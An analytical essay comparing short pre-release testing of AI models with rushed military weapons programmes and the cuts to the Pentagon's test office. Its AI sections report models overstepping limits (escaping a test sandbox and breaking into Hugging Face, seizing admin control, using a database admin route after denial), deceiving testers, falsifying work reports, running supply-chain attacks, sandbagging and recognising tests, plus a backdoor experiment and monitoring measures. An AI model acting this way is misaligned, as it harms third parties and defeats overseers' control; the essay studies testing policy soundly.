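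The missile gap is better evidence that the US misjudged its rival than that the misjudgement affected testing. The US Air Force put its first Atlas missiles on alert in 1959, while test flights continued. But in the mid-1950s, before the gap became a political issue, it had already decided to test the missile, produce it and build its bases at the same time. Fear of Soviet missiles was one reason for that plan, though the inflated forecasts of the late 1950s came too late to explain it.

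AI companies can judge their rivals more accurately than militaries can in one respect, because anyone can test a competitor's model on the day it goes on sale. They know much less about the models that competitors use only internally, which would matter most in a race to automate research.

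## What shortened testing at AI companies has missed

The value of another week of testing depends on what testers would find. AI companies' past releases give some evidence, though the companies seldom publish how long they tested a model.

### From six months to three days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups less time and fewer resources to test its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The report cited eight people familiar with the matter and came while o3 was awaiting release. In July 2024, the Washington Post had published a similar account of GPT-4o, in which employees said OpenAI had squeezed tests for dangerous capabilities into a single week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

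The table adds GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

| Model | Release | Reported time | What the time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | six months | OpenAI's safety research, testing and repairs |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | one week | OpenAI's own tests for dangerous capabilities |
| o3 | April 2025 | days | evaluations by some staff and outside groups |
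| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | three days | one outside evaluator's tests for deception and sabotage |

These periods cover different work, so the fall is less steep than it looks. OpenAI's six months for GPT-4 included fixing the problems testers found, while the single week for GPT-4o applied to a narrower set of tests. OpenAI reported in GPT-4o's system card that outside red-teamers worked on versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, from about two months before its release to more than a month after. The account of o3 has better support. METR wrote that it had tested the model before release in a relatively short time and with only simple tools, and that more effort would probably have drawn better performance from it.

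The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had skipped some of the most demanding testing. The company had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models for misuse, such as making biological weapons. According to The Decoder, it had done this only with older, less capable models, and its safety report on o3-mini gives such a result only for GPT-4o. Anyone can check the report for these results, so it is better evidence of limited testing than an anonymous claim about the number of days spent. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

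Some safety reports came out only after the models were released. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, nearly three months after release. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in late August. All three companies may have finished their tests on time, but customers were using the models before outsiders could see the test results. Publishing late can also hide the fact that a company tested late.

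People who think a test was too short are more likely to talk to a reporter than people who were satisfied with it, so the anonymous accounts probably overrepresent complaints. They also cover only the time allowed for testing. By July 2026 some outside testers were again complaining of getting days instead of weeks with a model, but they had other problems too, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often shared one connection to the model and quickly reached its usage cap. Harder tests also cost more. One evaluation company wanted to build a test around unpublished software flaws and found that a single flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before the first run.

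There is some direct evidence that calendar time matters. A person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week test would have missed them, though better tools may since have made such discoveries faster.

### A test that became an attack

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models, one of them still unreleased, could hack in an isolated environment without internet access. According to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), the models looked for the answers instead of solving the problems. They found previously unknown software flaws, moved through OpenAI's internal network and reached a computer with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face stored the answers and broke into its systems using stolen passwords and more unknown flaws. There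 they accessed a limited number of internal datasets and obtained some service credentials.

About 700 agents took part in the attack, communicating with each other and trying to hide their activity, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. OpenAI apparently did not know about it until Hugging Face described it publicly roughly a week later. Astra was not involved, but in a separate internal test, an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and staff did not notice immediately.

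Anthropic had this problem too. Later in July, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own tests. A misconfiguration had left an outside test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

The break-even rule for another week of testing left out this kind of harm. If *r* is the chance that a week of testing causes damage outside the company, and *h* is the size of that damage, the week is worthwhile only if

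Δ*p* × *H* > *C* + *r* × *h*

In the earlier example, a week of testing lowered the chance of a $50 billion failure by one percentage point. A 1% chance that the test would cause a failure of that size would cancel the benefit. If the test could cause only $1 billion in damage, the same 1% chance would add $10 million to the week's expected cost, and the test would still be well worth running. The case for longer testing of a model that can hack therefore depends on how well the company can contain it.

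For decades, missile testers have cleared the range and had a safety officer ready to destroy a missile that leaves its course. OpenAI has been building a similar safeguard. When one of its research models reached the internet in September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. By November the company had a "Control Room" that could cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. In July, it would not have helped until someone noticed the attack and gave that order.

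OpenAI's later tests suggest that a short test could have revealed the fault before July, if anyone had thought of it. After the attack, the company took some of the hardest problems from the benchmark involved and planted a second copy of each answer in surrounding infrastructure that the model was not supposed to touch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, mounted a substantial attack on these planted copies in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. At that rate, two runs have an 80% chance of exposing the behaviour. With more time, people might have thought of this test sooner, but running the same tests for another month would not have given them the idea.

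Astra never attacked the two services planted as bait. OpenAI cautions that because the test covered only those two, the result is little evidence of how Astra would behave on other tasks. The AI Security Institute also considers past incidents a valuable guide to what to test, but calls the search for failures that no earlier model has shown an "urgent and open technical question".

### What outside testers concluded about GPT-6 Astra

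Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage before its release. It had three days, two of them with fast access to a version whose written reasoning it could read. In one task, the model had to label data for a simulated research project. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Three days were enough to measure a failure rate below 0.2%, which human testers could hardly have done in GPT-4's six months of testing.

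Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo believed the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

A large OpenAI test shows how much the number of trials matters. The company took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work with AI models and had Astra and Sol each produce the next step, while another model simulated the software tools. An AI monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user had asked Astra to add fake users to a test workspace. When Astra was denied access through the normal route, it connected to the database as an administrator and added them there.

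A tester who tried 500 of these tasks would have had about a 27% chance of seeing one of Astra's serious faults, rising to 96% with 5,000 tasks. Because computers can run the tasks in parallel, finding faults this rare depends more on money and access than on time.

The AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attempt a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people install. It gave the model hard cybersecurity problems in a simulation that included failed earlier attempts and an internet connection that seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. According to Help Net Security, it completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. The institute had switched off the classifiers that normally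 block such activity.

OpenAI gives a lower rate for Astra in the system card, 60 of 499 runs (12%), when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits. The two figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting. Attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, but customers do not always write clear instructions. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

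Astra was safer than Sol in OpenAI's tests but more dangerous in the institute's test. Both results can be right, and part of the difference may be skill, since a more capable model can complete attacks that an older one would abandon or get wrong. The institute also found no sign that Astra sabotaged safety research.

Despite the short testing, OpenAI knew about the supply-chain attacks when it released Astra. The system card it published that day described them and the extra monitoring it had added. Yeni Şafak reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Astra had also gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures. Since OpenAI released the model anyway, a longer test would have changed the outcome only if it had found something worse.

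Outside testing continued after the release. In December the institute reported that Astra had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Half of Astra's runs took longer than 42.6 hours. The network had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The result is consistent with OpenAI's assessment, since the company had already put Astra at its "Critical" level for hacking in September. The institute had to build the network before it could run the test, with help from a security company. Such work probably takes months, so testers have to begin long before they see the model.

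### Models that recognise a test

Testers measure evaluation awareness mainly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. They count how often the model remarks that it may be in a test. The system card gives these rates:

| Test | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception tests, very high reasoning setting | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) | 41.1% |
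| Apollo's deception tests, highest reasoning setting | not given | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 9.6% |

In the employees' original coding sessions, which involved several models, the rate of suspicion was 0.76%. OpenAI's simulation was therefore much closer to real use than Apollo's tests were, but Astra's rate in the simulation was still higher than the rate for those models in real work.

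To see what this does to a test result, let *a* be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, and *f* its failure rate when it does not. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, testers will observe a failure rate of

(1 − *a*) × *f*

When *a* is 50%, the observed rate is half the real one, which testers can allow for. When *a* is 99% and the real failure rate is 1%, 10,000 runs will show about one failure, so testers will report a rate of 0.01%, a hundred times too low. Another week might allow 10,000 more runs, but these would only make testers more confident in the same wrong rate.

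Testers can leave out the runs in which the model mentions a test. When OpenAI did this with its simulated coding tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is fairly good evidence that awareness of being tested did not produce the improvement, as long as the model writes down what it suspects. But OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra could also do badly on a test without being caught when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI has not shown that Astra does this unprompted, but the measured rates of awareness could still be too low.

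Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that the institute's cybersecurity simulation might be fake, and it may have attacked partly because it believed no real system was at risk. If so, the test overstated the danger. That is only partly reassuring, because in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

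Extra time helps if testers use it to make tests more realistic. OpenAI checked its simulation by showing a model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asking it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated session 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Such a simulation requires records of real work, which a company has but an outside evaluator usually lacks. The benefit may also fade as models improve. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra.

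Outside testers also disagreed about the newer model's biological capabilities. One group found large improvements, while another found a mixture of gains and losses. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. The groups used different tests, which could explain the disagreement just as well, and more runs of the same tests would not show which explanation is right.

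### A withheld model and earlier reviews

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting, which may also have made it worse at stopping.

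OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 is the clearest case in the record of tests changing a release decision. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model still had a fault of the kind that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI says in the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It may still be better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, because OpenAI compared it only with GPT-6 Astra.

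OpenAI has also moved some of its checks to an earlier point. Before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment tests that could block its use, followed by a period of restricted access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, sets out three stages, and a model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next:

- **Research:** OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, closed environments with no live internet access, and continuously runs break-out tests like those of its September pause.
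- **Internal deployment:** the model can reach more systems, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and on limits to what the model may do, and monitors every use that involves tools.
- **External deployment:** OpenAI assesses the protections again for customers' wider access.

There may be checks within the research stage too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration. The guidelines also advise developers to track whether a model recognises tests and to set limits that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The risk is that a developer could meet a limit on test awareness by training the model to stop mentioning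 its suspicions.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wrote that testing should happen earlier because external deployment "is just no longer the important barrier for harm". The July attack supports this view. The new precautions require more computing. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The precautions also delayed some testing at first, because OpenAI paused many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems.

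Testing at OpenAI has therefore moved earlier, by the company's account, but it is harder to say whether it has become longer. OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases, and the wait for GPT-6.2 is consistent with that, but the company spent some of the wait on repairs and has not said how many days it spent on tests. Apollo had its three days with Astra after OpenAI had started to tighten its rules, so outside testers were not clearly getting more time by September. Outsiders could see whether the extra time went into testing if OpenAI published the start and end dates of each test and the version of the model that testers used.

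## What early fielding of military systems has shown

The American armed forces have put unfinished equipment into service for decades. Official inquiries into the results describe billions of dollars wasted and deaths from friendly fire, but also a rushed purchase that probably saved lives.

### A gun and a fighter that went into production early

In the late 1970s the US Army wanted a new anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, to protect its troops from Soviet helicopters. Managers scheduled less testing than usual before production, hoping to have the gun in service within six and a half years. The contract fixed prices for three yearly batches, but only if the Army ordered each by a set date, whether or not the gun worked by then. GAO warned in its 1983 report *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* that the Army had also cancelled the government's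 own reliability tests and left some of that work to the contractor and the project manager.

Nobody assessed the Army's Sergeant York air-defence gun under realistic battlefield conditions until 1985, in its fourth year of production. It had met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that testers checked, but the Pentagon's new test office judged it ineffective at air defence and unsuitable for combat, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986). The Army considered the gun significantly better than the weapon it was meant to replace. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger sided with the test office and cancelled the programme after the Army had received 64 of a planned 614 guns.

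The Pentagon had spent $1.8 billion by then. Time reported that the battlefield tests cost $54 million, or 3% of that sum. If the Army had run such tests before its first production order in 1982, it might have avoided much of the $789 million it agreed to pay for the first two batches. It might also have chosen to delay the gun rather than cancel it, because the prototypes were less mature than expected.

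The Army gained less time than it had hoped. When Weinberger cancelled the gun, the Army did not expect to have it in service before March 1987, ten years after the program began. Seven other major Army systems had taken 12 years on average, so rushing may have saved some time, but GAO could not separate the effects of rushing from those of the gun's technical problems.

Weinberger still defended starting production before testing was finished. In the Los Angeles Times' *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (1985), he called finishing all tests first "a luxury of time" that the country did not have while Soviet helicopters were improving. Early production is a gamble, and it failed with the Sergeant York, but he had a point. GAO found that the B-1B bomber and two types of missile had also gone into production with too little operational testing, and all three stayed in service for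 decades.

The Pentagon began buying the F-35 fighter with almost all of the flight testing still to come. The aircraft was good enough to keep, but testers later found cracks in the airframe and a tail hook on the Navy version that failed to catch the arresting wire. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office reported that modifying aircraft from the early orders would cost about $1.7 billion, only 3% of the roughly $58 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on aircraft before developmental flight testing ended. But modifications could not fix everything, and the Pentagon's test office later warned that some early F-35Bs might last only 2,100 flight hours instead of the planned 8,000.

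More testing beforehand would not have prevented the cracks, but fewer aircraft would have had them. If a repair costs $5 million per aircraft, fixing a fault costs $50 million when testers find it after ten deliveries and $1 billion when they find it after 200. The legal limit on production before operational testing did little to limit how many aircraft were built first. The Pentagon approved full-rate production only in March 2024, when it and its allies already had nearly 1,000 F-35s.

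Unlike repairs to the F-35, a software correction costs a developer almost the same to send to one user or a million. The F-35's repair costs are therefore a weak argument against releasing AI early, unless the faulty copies do harm before the correction arrives.

### Mine-resistant vehicles

In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, whose V-shaped hulls deflect the blast of a bomb underneath. Little happened until May 2007, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the Pentagon's most urgent purchase. Officials ordered from several manufacturers at once and began with explosive tests, while tests of reliability and handling continued during production. The Pentagon eventually bought about 27,000 vehicles for more than $40 billion.

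The mine-resistant, ambush-protected (MRAP) vehicle is the best military case for fielding a system quickly, partly because the most important test was quick. Testers could detonate a charge under a hull and learn the same day whether the people inside would have survived. South African forces had also used similar designs for decades, and the alternative was to leave troops in flat-bottomed Humvees that roadside bombs regularly destroyed.

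The vehicles were top-heavy and too large for many Afghan roads, and in June 2008 three American soldiers drowned when theirs rolled into a canal. More of the slower testing might have led to better driver training or an escape drill before then. But if the Pentagon had held the vehicles back for that testing, more soldiers would probably have died in Humvees.

The number of lives the vehicles saved is less clear. Pentagon officials put it in the thousands, but the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared Army units and found that the vehicles saved hardly any more lives than much cheaper ones with medium armour. If they are right, an earlier comparison of the two types could have saved billions of dollars. The longest delay had little to do with testing. The Pentagon's inspector general criticised the Marine Corps for failing to act promptly on the 2005 request.

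### A fault the Army already knew about

The Patriot air-defence system had been in service for almost 20 years when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. The crews also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The system's automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so the crews shot down roughly one in 20,500. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would have needed about 61,500 flights without a shootdown to show that the true rate was lower, which is more flights than there were in the whole war.

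Testers had already seen this fault. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the system's history for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that in a series of operational tests, Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed that crews would make up for the system's mistakes, but no one tested whether they could.

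The Defense Science Board was similarly puzzled that nobody had fixed the electronic system friendly aircraft use to identify themselves, since it had performed poorly in many exercises. Pilots knew about the danger too. In his last email home, Nathan White, who died in the F/A-18, named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported.

It would have been more useful to test an ordinary Patriot crew with a poor link to headquarters and a friendly aircraft whose transponder was broken than to spend another year on test firings, which would have added little. Both conditions were present when a Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder had a fault, and the battery's communications equipment was still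 on its way from the United States. The Patriot computer's criteria for recognising a radar-seeking missile were also so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders immediately had crews keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this change contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 less than two weeks later. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit White's F/A-18.

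The Air Force then stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission. Ballistic missiles usually arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the decision removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, no more missiles came. When the Army tested new software in 2006, crews still engaged friendly aircraft far too often.

### Maven's accuracy

Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, has had no comparable public inquiry. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, it scored 60% for identifying objects in 2024, against 84% for human analysts. These figures seem to have become public through Bloomberg's reporting in early 2024 rather than in an Army study. Kane and Chaudhry repeat them but do not say how many images the corps used, what the images showed or how long the analysts had.

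Those details would change what the score means. A program scores 60% if it misses 40 of 100 tanks, but also if it mistakes 40 buses for tanks in a set of 100 vehicles. A missed tank may survive to attack someone, while a bus mistaken for a tank may be attacked.

Maven can still be useful despite its lower score. If an analyst can examine pictures of ten tanks in an hour and a program can examine pictures of 100, the analyst will identify about eight tanks and the program 60. Analysts can also check the program's suggestions before anyone fires.

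Checking takes time, though. Maven's roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign against Iran averaged one every 86 seconds. If each check took ten minutes, 21 analysts each working one eight-hour shift could have checked them all. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which at that pace would require about 167 analysts working at all times.

The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and no accuracy figures newer than the 2024 score are public. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody, even inside the programme, knows how many of Maven's identifications were correct, but outsiders cannot be sure of that because the military may have secret figures. The 2024 score is a poor guide to Maven's accuracy in the campaign, which could have been higher or lower. By 2026 the military was using Maven together with Claude, and an Anthropic official said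 the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists, according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*.

### The missed demonstrations

Kane and Chaudhry report that the Department of War missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of Hegseth's seven lead AI projects and had not commented on their status by mid-August.

The department has not said why demonstrations were late, and a demonstration can be late because the software does not work yet. Security approval is a more likely cause than testing, which supporters of speed might blame. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive any test that the law did not require. The projects had only six months, and in a mid-2026 survey of the department's decision-makers, none reported getting security approval, called an authority to operate, in less time than that. This is still a guess,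 because some projects may have used networks and software that already had approval.

The department was also late in building its capacity to test. In the defence act of December 2025, Congress authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a committee to oversee it. By August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed and none existed. If testing did delay any of the projects, a shortage of testers may have been the reason.

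### How faults come to light after release

The case for releasing sooner depends on people noticing faults in use and repairing them in time. An AI company has good data for finding and repairing them, because it can log millions of requests a day and look up exactly what a user asked and what the model did.

Combat leaves much poorer records. The Defense Science Board studied Patriot for ten months and concluded that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong. The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado, while Hawley put it at less than ten seconds. In 2007 he wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a missile, but in 2017 he described a false track instead. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, according to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident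 Database.

A little arithmetic shows how much the number of uses matters. Let *p* be the chance that one use goes seriously wrong, *N* the number of uses a day, and *d* the share of failures that somebody recognises and reports. The average wait for the first report is then

1 / (*p* × *N* × *d*) days

The figures below are only for illustration.

| | Commercial chatbot | Targeting program |
|---|---|---|
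| Uses a day (*N*) | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Chance of serious failure (*p*) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Failures a day | 100 | 10 |
| Share reported (*d*) | 1% | 1% |
| Average wait for the first report | 1 day | 10 days |
| Average number of failures by then | 100 | 100 |

The company learns of the fault ten times sooner, but the average number of failures up to the first report is 1/*d*, however many people use the system. Having many users therefore helps a company act quickly but doesn't make early release any safer for those users. In a 38-day campaign, the developers of the targeting program would receive about four reports, which may be too few to reveal a pattern.

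Much depends on *d*, which varies widely. When a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft or a vehicle rolls into a canal, their own side finds out almost at once. But if a program mistakes a house for a command post, the error is harder to discover, because the strike destroys much of the evidence and the enemy may control the site. Even a well-known mistake may reveal little about the AI. An American strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than to a particular AI error.

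Companies overlook failures too, as OpenAI did with its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because a log is useful only if someone examines it.

When the military uses a commercial model, the company that made it may also not know what the model is doing. Anthropic discovered only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the raid on Venezuela in January 2026, Defense One reported. A former senior military official guessed that AI companies had one or two people, if any, on site to help users. Soldiers may then miss the model's mistakes because they don't know what to look for, and the people who understand the model best cannot see them.

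The Pentagon could raise *d* without waiting for reports from the battlefield. If independent analysts rechecked a random 50 of each day's 1,000 targets, they would find a serious error every two days on average, provided they recognised the errors they saw. At ten minutes a target, this would take about eight hours of work a day. Rechecking before the strikes would also prevent some of the harm. These checks would keep testing the system in service with little work, and would produce the accuracy figures missing from the public record on Maven.

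A company can update a model for all its customers within hours, whereas the Army had to retrain Patriot crews as well as change the software. But further training does not always remove a model's fault. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained models to misbehave when given a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety tests and still misbehaved after further safety training. Because the researchers planted the fault, the experiment does not show how often such faults arise by accident.

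Withdrawing a faulty system is more reliable than repairing it, as long as its users have something to go back to. A company can usually restore the previous model, but a commander who switches off a targeting program needs analysts who can still do the work by hand, and those skills fade. According to an Army briefing after the Patriot shootdowns, crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their ability to keep track of aircraft (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

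## Would an independent test office work for AI companies?

Several American politicians want the federal government to test frontier models before release. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for AI regulation that include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The closest existing precedent is the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983 because it did not trust the people who built and bought weapons to judge them. What has happened to the office since May 2025 also shows how an administration can weaken an independent tester without repealing the law behind it.

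### Powers to stop and powers to inform

The office's powers come from two sections of the U.S. Code: section 139, on the director, and section 4171, on operational testing. PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the first with the latest amendments.

| Part of the office | What the law provides | Effect on a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Director | The president appoints the director and the Senate confirms; a president who removes one must tell Congress why | None directly |
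| Separation | The director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons | None directly |
| Test plans | Operational testing of a major programme cannot start until the director approves the plan in writing | Can stop it |
| Data | The director may see any Pentagon record needed for the work and may send observers to tests | Informs |
| Reports to Congress | Congress gets the same text as the Secretary, plus an annual report | Informs |
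| Report before full-rate production | The department cannot make its final decision until Congress has the report | Can stop it until the report arrives |

If the Army plans to test a new radar without jamming, the director can refuse to approve the plan, and the test cannot begin. The radar cannot go beyond its first small production run without that test, so the Army has to add jamming or wait.

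The director can delay a weapon in this way but cannot reject it after a bad test. In Kirby's *Test subject*, former officials compare the office's job to grading the services' homework. Bad test results can still help end a program, as they did when Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York gun.

Some less prominent rules protect the testers' judgement. A weapon's programme pays for its tests from the weapon's budget but does not choose who judges them. The director decides how many copies of a major weapon to buy for testing. A firm that helped develop a weapon cannot advise the office on testing it unless the director waives the rule in writing, and the Pentagon's inspector general reviews every waiver.

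In December 2025, Congress exempted new software programmes from both of the office's powers to stop a programme. PolicyRisk's *§4171 Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces the exemption. The office can therefore only provide information about AI that the Pentagon now buys as software.

### How many people the office lost

Hegseth's May 2025 order left the office's legal powers unchanged but removed most of the people who used them. Action officers, the staff who assess individual weapons, told GAO for its June 2026 report that they now had more programmes to assess, programmes in fields they did not know well, or both.

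Press accounts differ on the size of the staff cut, mostly because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts before the order, 20 of them vacant. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) gives 118 civilian posts. A defence official told DefenseScoop that 94 people worked at the office, 82 civilians and 12 military staff.

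The order allowed for 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It therefore removed 76% of the 126 civilian posts but only 52% of the 94 people, which is why some reports describe a cut of about three-quarters and others just over half. The difference between the counts of 106 and 82 civilians is harder to explain, but they may come from different months.

A table in GAO's report adds to the confusion because its figures for May 2025 total only 89 civilian posts. Its totals for June 2025 (30) and January 2026 (45) match those in other accounts. The May column probably leaves out units that the reorganisation abolished. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), it abolished two units, one for networks, space and missile defence and one for strategy, policy and emerging technology.

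The recovery from 30 posts to 45 was uneven. The cybersecurity group fell from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine, while the land warfare group fell from 19 to four and had only five by January 2026. The office may therefore be better prepared to test AI than tanks, if it has kept its knowledge of hacking.

### Fewer programmes under oversight

The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025, after four years in which the number had never fallen below 237. Its civilian posts fell from 126 to 45, so the number of programmes per post rose from about two to almost four.

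Here too the published figures differ. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* counts 99 removals, including the Army's new rifle, while GAO's table implies 92. Breaking Defense describes the 173 as the number of programmes before the removals, but GAO's table shows it as the number left afterwards. Some of the removed programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so their removal wasn't a loss of oversight. In other cases, the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary, and outsiders can't tell how often a staff shortage influenced that decision.

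When the office's contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses stopped, the office also lost access for about two months to the test data the institute stored for it. The director had a legal right to the data throughout, but the office had no copy of its own. Staff also had fewer secure rooms in which to read classified results.

The order also abolished the office's senior deputy director positions, which were roughly equal in rank to a two-star general. Lower-ranking action officers now do those jobs alongside their own. A junior tester probably has a harder time telling a general that his weapon doesn't work.

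Military Times points out that GAO found a risk of "undocumented" faults but no actual case of one. Much of GAO's evidence comes from the remaining action officers, who have an interest in getting more colleagues. But the lack of a known case after a year is also weak evidence that there are no such faults, because a fault that nobody tested for would become known only once it caused trouble in the field.

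### Weapons that avoid the office

As of February 2026, about 110 efforts were using the middle tier, the Pentagon's faster route for prototypes and quick fielding. The test office oversaw 15 of them, or 14%, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more of these efforts.

Action officers told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. This is a possibility rather than a proven practice, and some of the 95 efforts outside the office's view may be too small to need its oversight. But a service that can choose between a route with an outside judge and one that usually has none has a clear incentive to use the second for programmes whose problems it most wants to hide, as well as for those in the greatest hurry.

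The law doesn't name middle-tier efforts, but it lets the director designate a programme as major for the office's purposes. The gap therefore exists partly because the office lacks staff and willingness. GAO suggested that Congress consider writing the middle tier into the law, which would take the decision away from a director who has too few staff.

### The reports that left the website

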